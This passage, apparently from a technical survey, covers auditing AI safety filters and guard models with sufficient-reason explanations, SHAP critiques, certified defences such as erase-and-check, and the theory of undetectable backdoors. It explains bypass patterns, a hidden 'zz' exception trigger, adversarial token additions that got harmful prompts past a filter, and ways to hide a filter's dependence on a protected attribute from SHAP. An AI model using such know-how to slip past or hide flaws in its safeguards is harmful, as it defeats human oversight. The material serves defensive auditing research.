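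Filters for toxic comments had a similar problem earlier. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as toxic. Dhara and Sheth (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that most work on auditing toxicity classifiers with explanations has focused on such identity terms.

### What a reason made of harmless words proves

The four-word filter flags a text if −2 + 3(bomb) + 2(make) + 1(how) − 2(game) exceeds 0. It has one reason for flagging that consists only of harmless conditions, {make, how, no game}. The filter therefore wrongly flags every harmless text that meets those conditions, such as "How do I make bread?"

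An auditor with access to the filter can confirm a spurious trigger without trusting the proof, by writing one harmless text that fits the reason, such as a recipe, and running the filter on it. If the filter flags the text, that is a false positive, whether the reason came from a verifier, a few hundred random samples or a guess. Spurious triggers are therefore much easier to establish than sufficiency, since nobody can yet prove that a set of words forces a large guard model to flag a text.

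A proof also shows how far the fault extends. Cooper and Amgoud's notion of coverage identifies all the inputs to which a reason applies. An auditor could count how many logged prompts contain the words and deal with the most common triggers first. The result holds only within the replacement set, so a proof that allowed only similar words in the other positions doesn't apply to a text on a different subject.

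A reason can contain a harmless word without being a fault. For example, {bomb, make} could be a sensible reason to flag a text, even though "make" is harmless. The auditor should look for reasons in which every word is harmless, then check whether the words are also harmless together.

### What a single reason can hide

An auditor who saw only {bomb, make} would have thought the four-word filter was working properly. The deletion algorithm returns {make, how, no game} for only 6 of the 24 possible deletion orders, so an auditor who picks an order at random has a 75% chance of missing this trigger.

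One way to avoid this is to ask about a word's role in all the reasons at once. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* defines three possibilities for a feature:

- It is **relevant** if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- It is **necessary** if it occurs in every one of them.
- It is **irrelevant** if it occurs in none.

For the text with "bomb", "make" and "how", all four features (the presence of these words and the absence of "game") are relevant, but none is necessary. For a text with "bomb", "make" and "game", the only reason is {bomb, make}, so those two words are necessary, and the presence of "game" and the absence of "how" are irrelevant.

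An auditor can decide whether a feature is necessary with a single sufficiency check, by letting that feature vary while holding all the others fixed. If the verdict can't change, the other features are sufficient, so they contain a minimal reason without that feature, and it isn't necessary. If the verdict can change, no set without that feature is sufficient, so it is necessary.

This check is feasible even for a guard model, and it doesn't need a verifier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the auditor can replace one token with every alternative and run the model 50,000 times. The answer is exact for texts of the same length. Testing every token of a 400-token prompt would take 20 million runs, so an auditor would probably test only a few suspicious tokens.

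But a spurious trigger often isn't necessary. The filter would still flag the text about bombs if "how" were missing, because other reasons remain. The auditor needs to know whether the word is relevant, which is much harder to decide. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* proves that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for filters in which adding a word can never turn a flag into a pass. Finding a single reason is easy for such filters, but a word missing from the reasons the auditor has found may still occur in one of the many others.

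Proving that a word is relevant can be easier than proving that it is irrelevant. To prove relevance, the auditor looks for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when the word is removed. Every minimal reason within that set must include the word. For example, {make, how, no game} guarantees a score of at least 1, but without "how" the score can fall to 0, so "how" is relevant. Failing to find such a set proves that the word is irrelevant only if the search was complete.

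### Are the harmless words needed, and are they enough?

Relevance doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones, since "make" counts as relevant whether the reason is {bomb, make} or {make, how, no game}. Testing a group of words together is often more useful.

La Malfa and colleagues use an exclusion test to check whether a verdict depends on words that shouldn't affect it. The user lists these protected words, and the program searches for a sufficient reason that contains none of them. No such reason exists exactly when changing only the protected words can flip the verdict. If such a change exists, the other words in the text aren't sufficient together, so no subset of them is sufficient either. If no such change exists, the other words are sufficient together and therefore contain a reason without protected words.

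The exclusion test therefore requires only one sufficiency check, in which the protected words can vary and the rest stay fixed. It is equivalent to Liu and Lorini's test for bias, which checks whether there is a contrastive explanation that contains only protected features.

An auditor of a safety filter should also reverse the test by holding the harmless words fixed and letting the harmful ones vary. The table applies both tests to the text about bombs.

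| Question | Held fixed | Free | Lowest score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the flag depend on the harmless words? | bomb | make, how, game | −1 | yes |
| Are the harmless words enough for a flag? | make, how, no game | bomb | 1 | yes |

The two answers can differ. For example, a filter might flag every text with "bomb" and also every text with both "make" and "how". If a text contains all three words, the exclusion test finds nothing wrong, because "bomb" is enough on its own. The reversed test shows that "make" and "how" together are also enough. An auditor who ran only the exclusion test would miss this trigger.

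The reversed test is also more practical for a guard model, since a harmful prompt may contain only a few harmful words. If it contains only one, the auditor can try every replacement. The exclusion test is practical when there are few protected words, as with a person's name, but not when they make up most of the text.

La Malfa and colleagues give two examples of the exclusion test. Both use a small network that reads the first ten words of a film review and is right about 80% of the time. One review begins with "Austin Powers in Goldmember", and the other mentions Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor. In both cases, every sufficient reason included part of a name, so the network's verdict depended on who or what the review was about.

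This doesn't necessarily mean that a different name would have changed the verdict. For the second review, the box of replacements covered 375 neighbours of each left-out word, and some of those may not have been names. The examples would be stronger if they included another actor's name that flipped the verdict. A list of real names would be a better replacement set for auditing a safety filter.

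### Do importance scores find the same words?

Most audits of neural filters use importance scores, because they are much easier to compute than sufficient reasons. Dhara and Sheth trained a RoBERTa classifier on comments from news websites and explained its decisions with two methods that produce such scores, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the actual text and adds up how strongly the classifier's score responds to each token along the way.

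The classifier labeled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but most of the comments were harmless. It flagged 314, and 118 of those flags were wrong. In the false positives that Dhara and Sheth examined, SHAP tended to give most of the weight to a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. One of these false positives was a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton and the "deplorable masses". Integrated Gradients spread the weight over more words, which made its explanations harder to interpret. For a comment the classifier correctly passed, the tokens with the highest scores included "away", "to" and "http".

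The examples only suggest which words might be spurious triggers. A high score for "deplorable" doesn't mean that the word alone is enough to trigger a flag, since the rest of the comment may have contributed. Dhara and Sheth also chose a few representative cases, so their results don't show how many of the 118 errors came from single words. An auditor could test "deplorable" by putting it into a range of harmless sentences and counting the flags.

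Scoring words by changing the text may be more reliable than scoring them from the model's internal workings. *Safety Reconstructed* compared two ways of finding the words that make a prompt unsafe. One masked each word in turn and measured the change in the guard model's score, and the other used the model's attention weights. The researchers then replaced the top-ranked words and checked the new prompts with another guard model. With the smallest number of replacements, that model classified 38% of the prompts as safe when the words were chosen by masking and 21% when they were chosen by attention.

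### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP calculates scores known as Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that these values can mislead people about which features matter. They show that an irrelevant feature can get a larger score than a relevant one.

We can see this in a small filter with the same structure as a decision tree in Marques-Silva's (2026) conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The filter flags a text that contains "game" only if the text also contains "real". It flags a text without "game" if the text contains "bomb" or "poison".

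Suppose the filter flags a text that contains "real" and "bomb" but neither "game" nor "poison". The minimal sufficient reasons for the flag are {bomb, no game} and {bomb, real}. The absence of "poison" is irrelevant. Let v(S) be the probability of a flag when the features in S keep their values and each other word is present with probability ½. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to v(S) when it joins S, taken over every order in which the features can be added.

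| Feature | In a minimal sufficient reason? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "bomb" present | yes, both | 0.292 |
| "real" present | yes, one | 0.125 |
| "game" absent | yes, one | 0.042 |
| "poison" absent | no | −0.083 |

The absence of "poison" has twice the weight of the absence of "game", although it is not part of any reason. If we know nothing about the text, the probability of a flag is 62.5%, and learning that "poison" is absent lowers it to 50%. Once we know that "bomb" is present and "game" is absent, learning about "poison" doesn't change the probability. The Shapley value averages over both situations, so it includes effects the word would have in very different texts.

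A defender of SHAP could reply that the minus sign is correct, because the absence of "poison" does make a flag less likely across all texts. On this view, Shapley values describe how each fact changes the expected verdict and shouldn't be read as a list of the features that force it. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help an auditor who uses the ranking to decide which words to investigate.

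Another possible defence is that the counterexamples are artificial. The early ones used only yes-or-no features and two classes, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends them to other kinds of features and more classes. These examples prove that misleading rankings are possible, but not that they are common in trained guard models. The argument also had a mixed reception. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) mentions that the NeurIPS conference, which had published the original SHAP paper, turned it down, and recommends reading the public reviews.

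The critics have since moved from rejecting Shapley values to correcting them. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes a new definition that avoids all the known bad cases, and changes to existing software that hardly affect its speed. In the example, a simple correction would set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. "Bomb" then gets ⅔, "real" and the absence of "game" get ⅙ each, and the absence of "poison" gets 0. But this version needs a sufficiency check for each set of features, so for a guard model it is at least as hard to compute as a reason.

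A filter's owner might also want to hide a spurious trigger. In *A Simple Scoring Function to Fool SHAP*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2023) give a rule that can adapt any scoring function, without access to the underlying data, so that SHAP doesn't reveal the function's dependence on a protected attribute. An exact exclusion test wouldn't have this weakness, because it directly checks whether changing the protected words can change the verdict.

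### When a meaningless fragment is enough

Some sufficient reasons make no sense to people. In 2021, Carter and colleagues applied their Sufficient Input Subsets method to image classifiers and found that some remained confident when 95% of an image was masked, even though people couldn't recognize anything in what was left. The researchers called this overinterpretation. The classifiers still did well on test images from the same source because the fragments reflected real statistical patterns in the dataset.

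*Safety Reconstructed* provides some related evidence. It showed guard models each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the estimated probability that the prompt was unsafe. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low probability to near certainty when a short fragment appeared. In one prompt, the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it within the prompt could reverse the verdict, even though the request was essentially the same.

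"Credit card details" is a meaningful phrase and a plausible warning sign, so this isn't quite overinterpretation. The test also never showed a fragment without the words before it. To look for overinterpretation in a text filter, an auditor could compute a short reason for each flag and show people only the words in it. If people can't tell why anyone would object to those words, the filter may be relying on a pattern in its training data. The auditor should then try the same words in complete sentences, because the filter may react strangely to a text full of masks.

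### From single reasons to general rules

Sufficient reasons are well suited to summarizing thousands of flagged texts because each one is a general rule. An auditor can compute a reason for one flagged text, set aside all the other flagged texts that satisfy it, and repeat with those that remain. The resulting list explains every flag, and each rule still guarantees that any text satisfying it will be flagged.

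The four-word filter flags 7 of the 16 possible combinations of words. The rule {bomb, no game} covers four of them, and {bomb, make} covers two more. The last combination stands out because neither of these sensible rules covers it. It has "make" and "how" but not "bomb" or "game", as in "How do I make bread?"

If a filter's reasons are long, this list could have almost as many rules as there are texts. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, compress the reasons further. They study a linear classifier that assigns scientific papers to topics based on the words in each paper and in papers linked to it by citations. They compute a minimal sufficient reason for each paper, train a decision tree to predict the classifier's output from the contents of that reason, and read the rules off the tree's branches.

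On a dataset of 2,708 papers, 77 rules reproduced 91% of the classifier's verdicts. An earlier method that didn't use sufficient reasons needed 318 rules and reproduced 79%. The rules had about eight conditions each, while half of the original sufficient reasons had more than 30. On the largest dataset, with almost 20,000 papers, 31 rules reproduced 99.9% of the verdicts.

These rules no longer guarantee a verdict, as Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge. A condition such as "the reason contains 'ignore'" also applies to a text's reason rather than to the text itself, so an auditor has to compute the reason before applying the rule. That reason already depends on the verdict the rule is supposed to predict, which probably makes the prediction easier. The method also only removes words from a text, so it would never find a condition like the absence of "game".

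*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* looks for one reason that covers a group of inputs. It averages the inputs and lets each feature in the reason vary within a range that depends on how much the group varies. This works for measurements such as blood pressure, and the researchers tested it on tables and handwritten digits. Averaging makes less sense for text, because the average of two prompts isn't a prompt.

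### When a word list is enough

Li and Liu use a much simpler method to find spurious triggers in their own filter. They give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, with no other text. No single token is an attack, so any token that the filter flags is suspicious. They then have a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts that contain these tokens, and add the prompts to the training data. According to Kholkar and Ahuja, the resulting filter classified 87% of NotInject correctly.

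Testing every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary takes only 50,000 short runs, which is practical for any filter, and requires no solver or access to the weights. When the trigger is a single word, this test will often reveal the same fault as a sufficient reason would.

But the test misses triggers that need more than one word. In the four-word filter, "make" alone scores 0 and "how" alone scores −1, so neither leads to a flag, but together they score 1. Testing all pairs would reveal this, but 50,000 tokens form about 1.25 billion pairs. The 113 words in NotInject form only 6,328 pairs and 234,136 groups of three, so an auditor could test all of these on a small filter. These tests would find only triggers made up of words on the list.

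A token that the filter flags on its own also isn't necessarily a sufficient reason, as with "bomb" in the four-word filter. A neural filter may react oddly to a one-word text but behave normally when the same word appears in a sentence, so the auditor has to test suspicious words in complete harmless texts, as NotInject does.

Sufficient reasons are most useful for finding triggers that nobody thought to test for. The search starts from a text that the filter flagged, so it can find an unexpected combination of words, a file format or a phrase from a company's standard email footer. For a guard model, the auditor can find candidates by sampling and then confirm each one with harmless texts. For a rule-based gate or a linear filter, a solver can prove that a particular word never contributes to a flag, which no list of test sentences can do.

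## Can they find harmful inputs that a filter lets through?

The reasons why a filter flags inputs can reveal spurious triggers. To find a harmful input that passes, an auditor needs either a reason why the filter passed an input or a failed attempt to prove that certain harmful words force a flag. For a rule-based gate, a solver can find harmful inputs that pass or prove that none exist. For a guard model, explanations can help the auditor understand a known miss, but they are much less useful for finding a first miss.

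### A bypass pattern is a reason for passing

A failed sufficiency check on a flagged text produces another text that keeps the fixed words but passes the filter. If the fixed words make any text containing them harmful, the auditor has found a harmful text that the filter lets through. Security researchers look for similar inputs, called adversarial examples. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) uses the term "constrained adversarial example" when part of the input has to stay the same.

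A bypass pattern is an implicant of "pass" that harmful texts can satisfy, so the filter misses every harmful text that fits it, not just one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) prove in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that every prime implicant of one verdict contradicts every prime implicant of the other on at least one feature. Otherwise some input could satisfy both and would have to receive both verdicts. In the four-word filter, {bomb, make} guarantees a flag and {game, no make} guarantees a pass, and they contradict each other on "make". A complete list of a filter's rules for flagging therefore determines its rules for passing.

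Ignatiev and colleagues also use these patterns to find the smallest change that flips a verdict. They pick the pattern closest to the input, make the changes it requires and leave everything else alone. For the text with "bomb", "make" and "how", all four patterns for passing are equally close:

| Pattern for passing | Changes to the text | Words in the new text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no bomb, no make | remove both | how | −1 |
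| no bomb, no how | remove both | make | 0 |
| no bomb, game | remove "bomb", add "game" | make, how, game | −1 |
| no make, game | remove "make", add "game" | bomb, how, game | 0 |

Only the last text still mentions a bomb. The filter correctly passes the other three, so they don't help the auditor find harmful inputs that it misses. To find those, the auditor should keep the harmful words fixed and look for changes to the rest of the text that make the filter pass it.

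The team demonstrated the method on a neural network that distinguishes handwritten fives from sixes. They allowed only a small patch of black-or-white pixels to vary, with 20 pixels in one image and 7 in the other. In the larger patch, any single black pixel guaranteed a "5", and only an all-white patch gave a "6". Twenty such pixels allow about a million images, far fewer than the number of texts possible when just two words can vary.

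### Searching a rule-based gate for gaps

An auditor looking for harmful requests that a gate lets through must first specify which requests it should always block. Suppose the auditor of GlassGate, the research gate with eight blocking rules, decides that no agent should email personal data to a public domain. The auditor fixes the tool, the domain and the personal-data flag, lets the other seven fields vary, and checks whether the gate always blocks the request.

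Rule 5 protects personal data only when the declared intent is external sharing. A request to email personal data therefore passes the filter if it declares a "routine" intent, asks for "read" scope and carries no credentials, because none of the eight rules applies. Those three fields and the email tool together form a minimal sufficient reason for the pass. "Read" scope and "routine" intent exclude six of the rules, as in the earlier file-deletion example. The email tool excludes rule 2, and the absence of credentials excludes rule 1.

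The reason includes neither the domain nor the personal-data flag, so the gate allows every such email, whatever personal data it contains and wherever it goes. Whether this is dangerous depends on the system around the gate, for example whether an agent with "read" scope can send email at all. If the check had succeeded, it would have proved that no request of this kind gets through.

This works because three fields are enough to describe the harm. Nobody can define all harmful text this way, so the auditor of a text filter has to start from particular harmful words or examples.

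### A filter with a hidden exception

Take a new filter that reads texts of exactly four words. It flags any text that contains "attack", unless the meaningless token "zz" also appears. It therefore flags "they attack at dawn" but passes "they attack at zz". An auditor who doesn't know about "zz" asks why the filter flagged the first text. The answer depends on the replacement set:

| What may replace the left-out words | Reason for the flag | Does the audit reveal "zz"? |
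|---|---|---|
| Any of 50,000 tokens, with a proof | all four words | yes, in the counterexamples |
| Synonyms only, with a proof | "attack" | no |
| A mask token | "attack" | no |
| Random tokens, with 299 samples per check | "attack" in about 96% of audits | rarely |

In the first row, the auditor can't leave any word out of the explanation. If "they", "at" or "dawn" is free to change, it could become "zz", which would let the text pass. If "attack" is free, nearly every replacement lets the text pass. The explanation for any other text that this filter flags must also include every word.

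The reason is then useless, because a filter that flagged only this exact sentence would have the same reason. The useful information is in the failed checks. Freeing "dawn" produces the counterexample "they attack at zz", and freeing "they" produces "zz attack at dawn". An auditor who keeps these texts will soon notice that they all contain "zz". This would probably be harder with a neural filter, since the trigger might be only one of many gibberish strings that change the verdict.

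In the second row, the proof is correct and the explanation looks ideal. The filter flagged a text about an attack because of the word "attack", and it would still flag the text if the other words were replaced with any of their synonyms. The proof doesn't cover inputs containing "zz", because "zz" isn't a synonym of anything.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, study this dependence on the replacement set for explanations that hold within a chosen distance of the input. In their example, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. If features outside the reason can take any value, the only sufficient reason for the input (1, 1, 1) consists of all three features. If the changes to those features can total at most 1, x₁ alone is sufficient, because 4x₁ stays at 4 and x₂ + x₃ can't rise above 3.

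They describe a reason of this kind as a minimal set of features that, once fixed, leaves no adversarial example within the distance. Each check is an ordinary search for adversarial examples with some features held fixed, so an auditor can use existing robustness tools. The result for the filter with the hidden exception depends on how the auditor measures distance. If distance is the number of changed words, a limit of one word is enough to expose "zz". If it is the distance between word vectors, the exception stays hidden unless the limit is large enough to reach the vector for "zz".

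### Explaining the texts that passed

The exception is easy to see when the auditor asks for an explanation of an input that passed. For "they attack at zz", the only minimal sufficient reason is "zz" in the last position, which is the bypass pattern. This holds even when any token may replace the other words.

An ordinary text such as "they meet at dawn" passes because it doesn't contain "attack", but replacing any of its words with "attack" would block it, so the only reason for the pass is the whole text. Passes usually need long reasons, as in GlassGate, so an unusually short one is a warning sign. It could also be harmless, for example if the owner deliberately lets through everything from a trusted sender.

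Randomly sampled tokens rarely include "attack", so this filter passes almost every random text, and even an empty set of words seems sufficient for a pass. The auditor should therefore keep "attack" fixed and test which other words the text needs to pass. When random tokens replace "zz", the filter almost always flags the text, so a few runs are enough to identify "zz" as important. This also works for a large guard model if someone can identify the harmful words.

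A hidden trigger such as "zz" is much easier to explain than to find, because the auditor can explain it only with a text that contains it. A log of passed texts will include one only if somebody has used the exception. Otherwise the auditor has to search for the pattern, perhaps by adding tokens to a text that the filter is known to flag. Trying every single token is feasible, but there are 125 trillion patterns of three tokens, so exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as patterns get longer.

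### Verifying a region around known harmful texts

Another approach is to look for misses among a filter's activations instead of among texts. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, do this for classifiers that turn each text into a single vector and apply a linear formula to it at the last layer. Their method has three steps:

1. Run 10,000 harmful texts through the classifier and record the vector for each.
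2. Draw a region around these vectors, such as a box that gives each coordinate a minimum lᵢ and a maximum uᵢ.
3. Calculate the lowest score anywhere in the region. If it is above the threshold, the classifier flags every text whose vector lies in the region.

For a box, the third step takes one line of arithmetic:

lowest score = b + the sum over all coordinates of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

Here wᵢ are the weights of the last layer and b is its constant. Each coordinate takes whichever limit lowers the score most, as in the sorting method for linear filters when every feature is free. The classifier then maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, which preserves the order. The result is exact, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of coordinates.

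For example, suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the classifier flags scores above 0. Two harmful texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2), which score 1 and 3, so the classifier correctly flags both. The box around them fails the test because it also contains the corner (1, 2), which scores −1, but there may be no text that produces that vector.

To reduce this problem, Kezins and colleagues rotate each box to fit the vectors more tightly. In the example, the rotated box is the line between the two points, where the score never falls below 1. They also try several smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. As an alternative to boxes, they fit Gaussian distributions to the vectors and calculate the probability that a vector drawn from these distributions scores above the threshold.

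The team trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The Llama classifier is close in size to Llama Guard 4. The 10,000 harmful texts came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. Each classifier had a normal threshold, chosen to balance false positives and false negatives, and a strict one, low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a test set.

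Every configuration of boxes failed for all three classifiers, at both thresholds. The Gaussian results varied:

| Classifier | Harmful test texts caught (normal threshold) | Gaussian certificate (normal) | Gaussian certificate (strict) | Harmless test texts flagged (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

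(Llama's two thresholds are the same.)

### Do the failed boxes prove that the filters are unsafe?

Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that none offers a strict guarantee. The calculation proves that each failed configuration contains a vector that the classifier would pass, but not that any harmful text produces that vector. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can turn these vectors back into text, so the method can't show an auditor what the filter would miss.

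To check whether the holes were real, the team ran the classifiers on the original 10,000 texts. Some scored as low as 0.07 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama, far below both thresholds. The examples include lists of insulting stereotypes about women and Chinese people. The filters therefore miss harmful texts, but an auditor could have learned this just by running them on the same texts. The low scores also mean that a single box around all 10,000 vectors had to fail, because it contained vectors that the classifier already got wrong. The smaller boxes are somewhat more informative, since the clustering method can leave out unusual texts.

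The boxes also describe harmful text poorly. The team built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and tested them on 100 others. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the new texts, and several boxes together contained at most 28%. Even a successful proof for the single box would not have covered most harmful texts of the same kind.

Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the way Llama spreads harmful texts over a wide region. The number of coordinates probably matters too. On any one coordinate, a new text has a chance of 2 in 9,901 of falling outside the range of the other 9,900. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and if these varied independently, the chance of staying inside on all of them would be

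(1 − 2/9,901)^4,096 ≈ 44%.

A box would therefore miss more than half of new texts even if they came from exactly the same distribution.

The Gaussian certificates cover more of the new texts, up to 97% for Llama, but they depend on how well the distributions fit. Llama caught every harmful text in the test set but got a lower certificate than GPT-2, which missed 15%. This may be because Llama's vectors have too many coordinates for the team to model how they vary together. BERT got 100% at the strict threshold, even though it missed at least one of the 10,000 texts, which scored below that threshold. It also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts at this threshold.

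Even a box that passed the test would be of limited use for checking a particular text. To find out whether the text's vector lies in the box, the auditor has to run the model up to the last layer, and computing the actual verdict from there takes only one more step.

### A guarantee against added words

A developer can build a system that cancels out the effect of additions to a prompt instead of analyzing a filter to find which ones get past it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced such a system, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It runs an existing filter on the full prompt and on versions with up to d tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

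To prove this, suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and someone adds at most d tokens to get it past the filter. One of the shortened versions leaves out exactly the added tokens and is therefore identical to P. The filter flags that version, so the system flags the altered prompt.

This holds for any filter and any added tokens. The developer doesn't need a verifier or even access to the filter's weights, so the proof works as well for a large guard model. With added tokens, the system catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts as the filter alone catches without them. Kumar and colleagues measured the filter's share on a standard set of harmful requests and found that Llama 2, which they instructed to act as a filter, caught 92% of 520 prompts, while DistilBERT, a small model that they fine-tuned, caught 100% of 120. Without erase-and-check, 20 added tokens were enough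 to get all the harmful prompts in one test past DistilBERT.

Erase-and-check also makes it easy to prove that a set of words is sufficient. Suppose the filter flags a short text W on its own, and the system tries erasing every combination of up to d tokens. The system will then flag every text that consists of W and at most d other tokens, in any position. One run of the filter on W is enough to prove this. In the four-word filter, "bomb" alone scores 1, so with d = 20 the system flags every text that consists of "bomb" and up to 20 other words, even if one of them is "game".

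However, erase-and-check can turn a bypass pattern into a spurious trigger. The four-word filter passes "How do I make a game?" because it scores −1, but erase-and-check flags it because the score is 1 without "game". Each extra version checked adds another chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake.

Kumar and colleagues reduced this risk by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. When they erased up to 20 tokens from the end of each prompt, the system still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But these prompts were general questions on subjects like solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. The system might do much worse on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions from security staff.

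The other drawback is the amount of computation, which depends on where the added tokens can appear. The table shows how many shortened versions the system has to check for a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

On prompts of at most 33 tokens, checking for scattered tokens with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt for up to two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. In an experiment that erased tokens from the end of each prompt, testing a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of the altered prompts, but the guarantee no longer holds when some versions are skipped.

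### Certificates since erase-and-check

The proof of erase-and-check covers only added tokens. If someone rewords the harmful request itself, erasing tokens won't recover the original. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that erasing more tokens made no difference for harmful prompts without a removable addition.

Most newer certificates use randomized smoothing, which combines a model's results on many randomly altered copies of a text, as the older method MuS does. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses it to certify that a text classifier's verdict stays the same under any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to a set number. The guarantee covers some rewording, but it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because it relies on random samples.

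Smoothing is less efficient than erase-and-check against additions. Kumar and colleagues show that if the system flagged a prompt only when most of the versions looked harmful, it could guarantee protection against at most d/2 tokens added at the end. Erase-and-check can guarantee protection against d tokens because it flags a prompt when even one version looks harmful. It protects only against harmful prompts altered to look harmless, since few people would try to get their own harmless prompts blocked.

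Other certificates protect the language model's answers directly. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, collects answers to several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. Its original guarantee assumed that an attacker's addition always stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the addition usually stops working, and developers estimate how often from data. The new guarantee is more realistic but only as reliable as the estimate, which could be wrong for a new kind of attack.

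Two papers continue this work. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), each copy of the prompt keeps all of its structural tokens but only a random selection of its content tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also uses smoothing, and reports that its defence works against attacks designed to defeat it.

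These certificates hold only when an attacker changes a limited amount of the input, and they don't explain the filter's verdict. As with MuS, they apply only when the filter runs with the erasing or voting.

### Can a flaw stay hidden from every audit?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The backdoor lets them change the classifier's verdicts, and in some cases it is undetectable even with full access to the weights.

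This result also limits verifiers, which prove properties of the classifier instead of testing examples. A verifier that is never wrong can't certify that a classifier with such a flaw is robust. If the verifier is also fast, it can't certify the clean version either, because anyone could then use its answers to tell the two apart. Every fast and correct verifier must therefore fail to reach a conclusion on classifiers of this kind. Similarly, no fast explanation method can always find the hidden pattern, because it would then be an efficient test for that pattern.

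The result is most relevant when the auditor doesn't trust whoever trained the filter. The version with full access to the weights covers only two simple kinds of model, so it may not apply to transformers. The result also doesn't rule out other safeguards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process, including its random choices. They also show that averaging a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input can neutralize a hidden flaw without finding it, if the user knows roughly how large a change to the input triggers the flaw.

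A filter with no hidden flaw can still be inadequate for the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, also under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The models in the proof are contrived, so the theorem doesn't show that today's guard models face prompts of this kind. It does show that an audit of the filter alone can't always establish that the whole system is safe. An explanation can correctly account for why the filter passed a prompt without indicating what the main model will do with it, so the auditor also has to test the filter and the model together. The theorem concerns filters that work without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't directly apply to activation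 probes.
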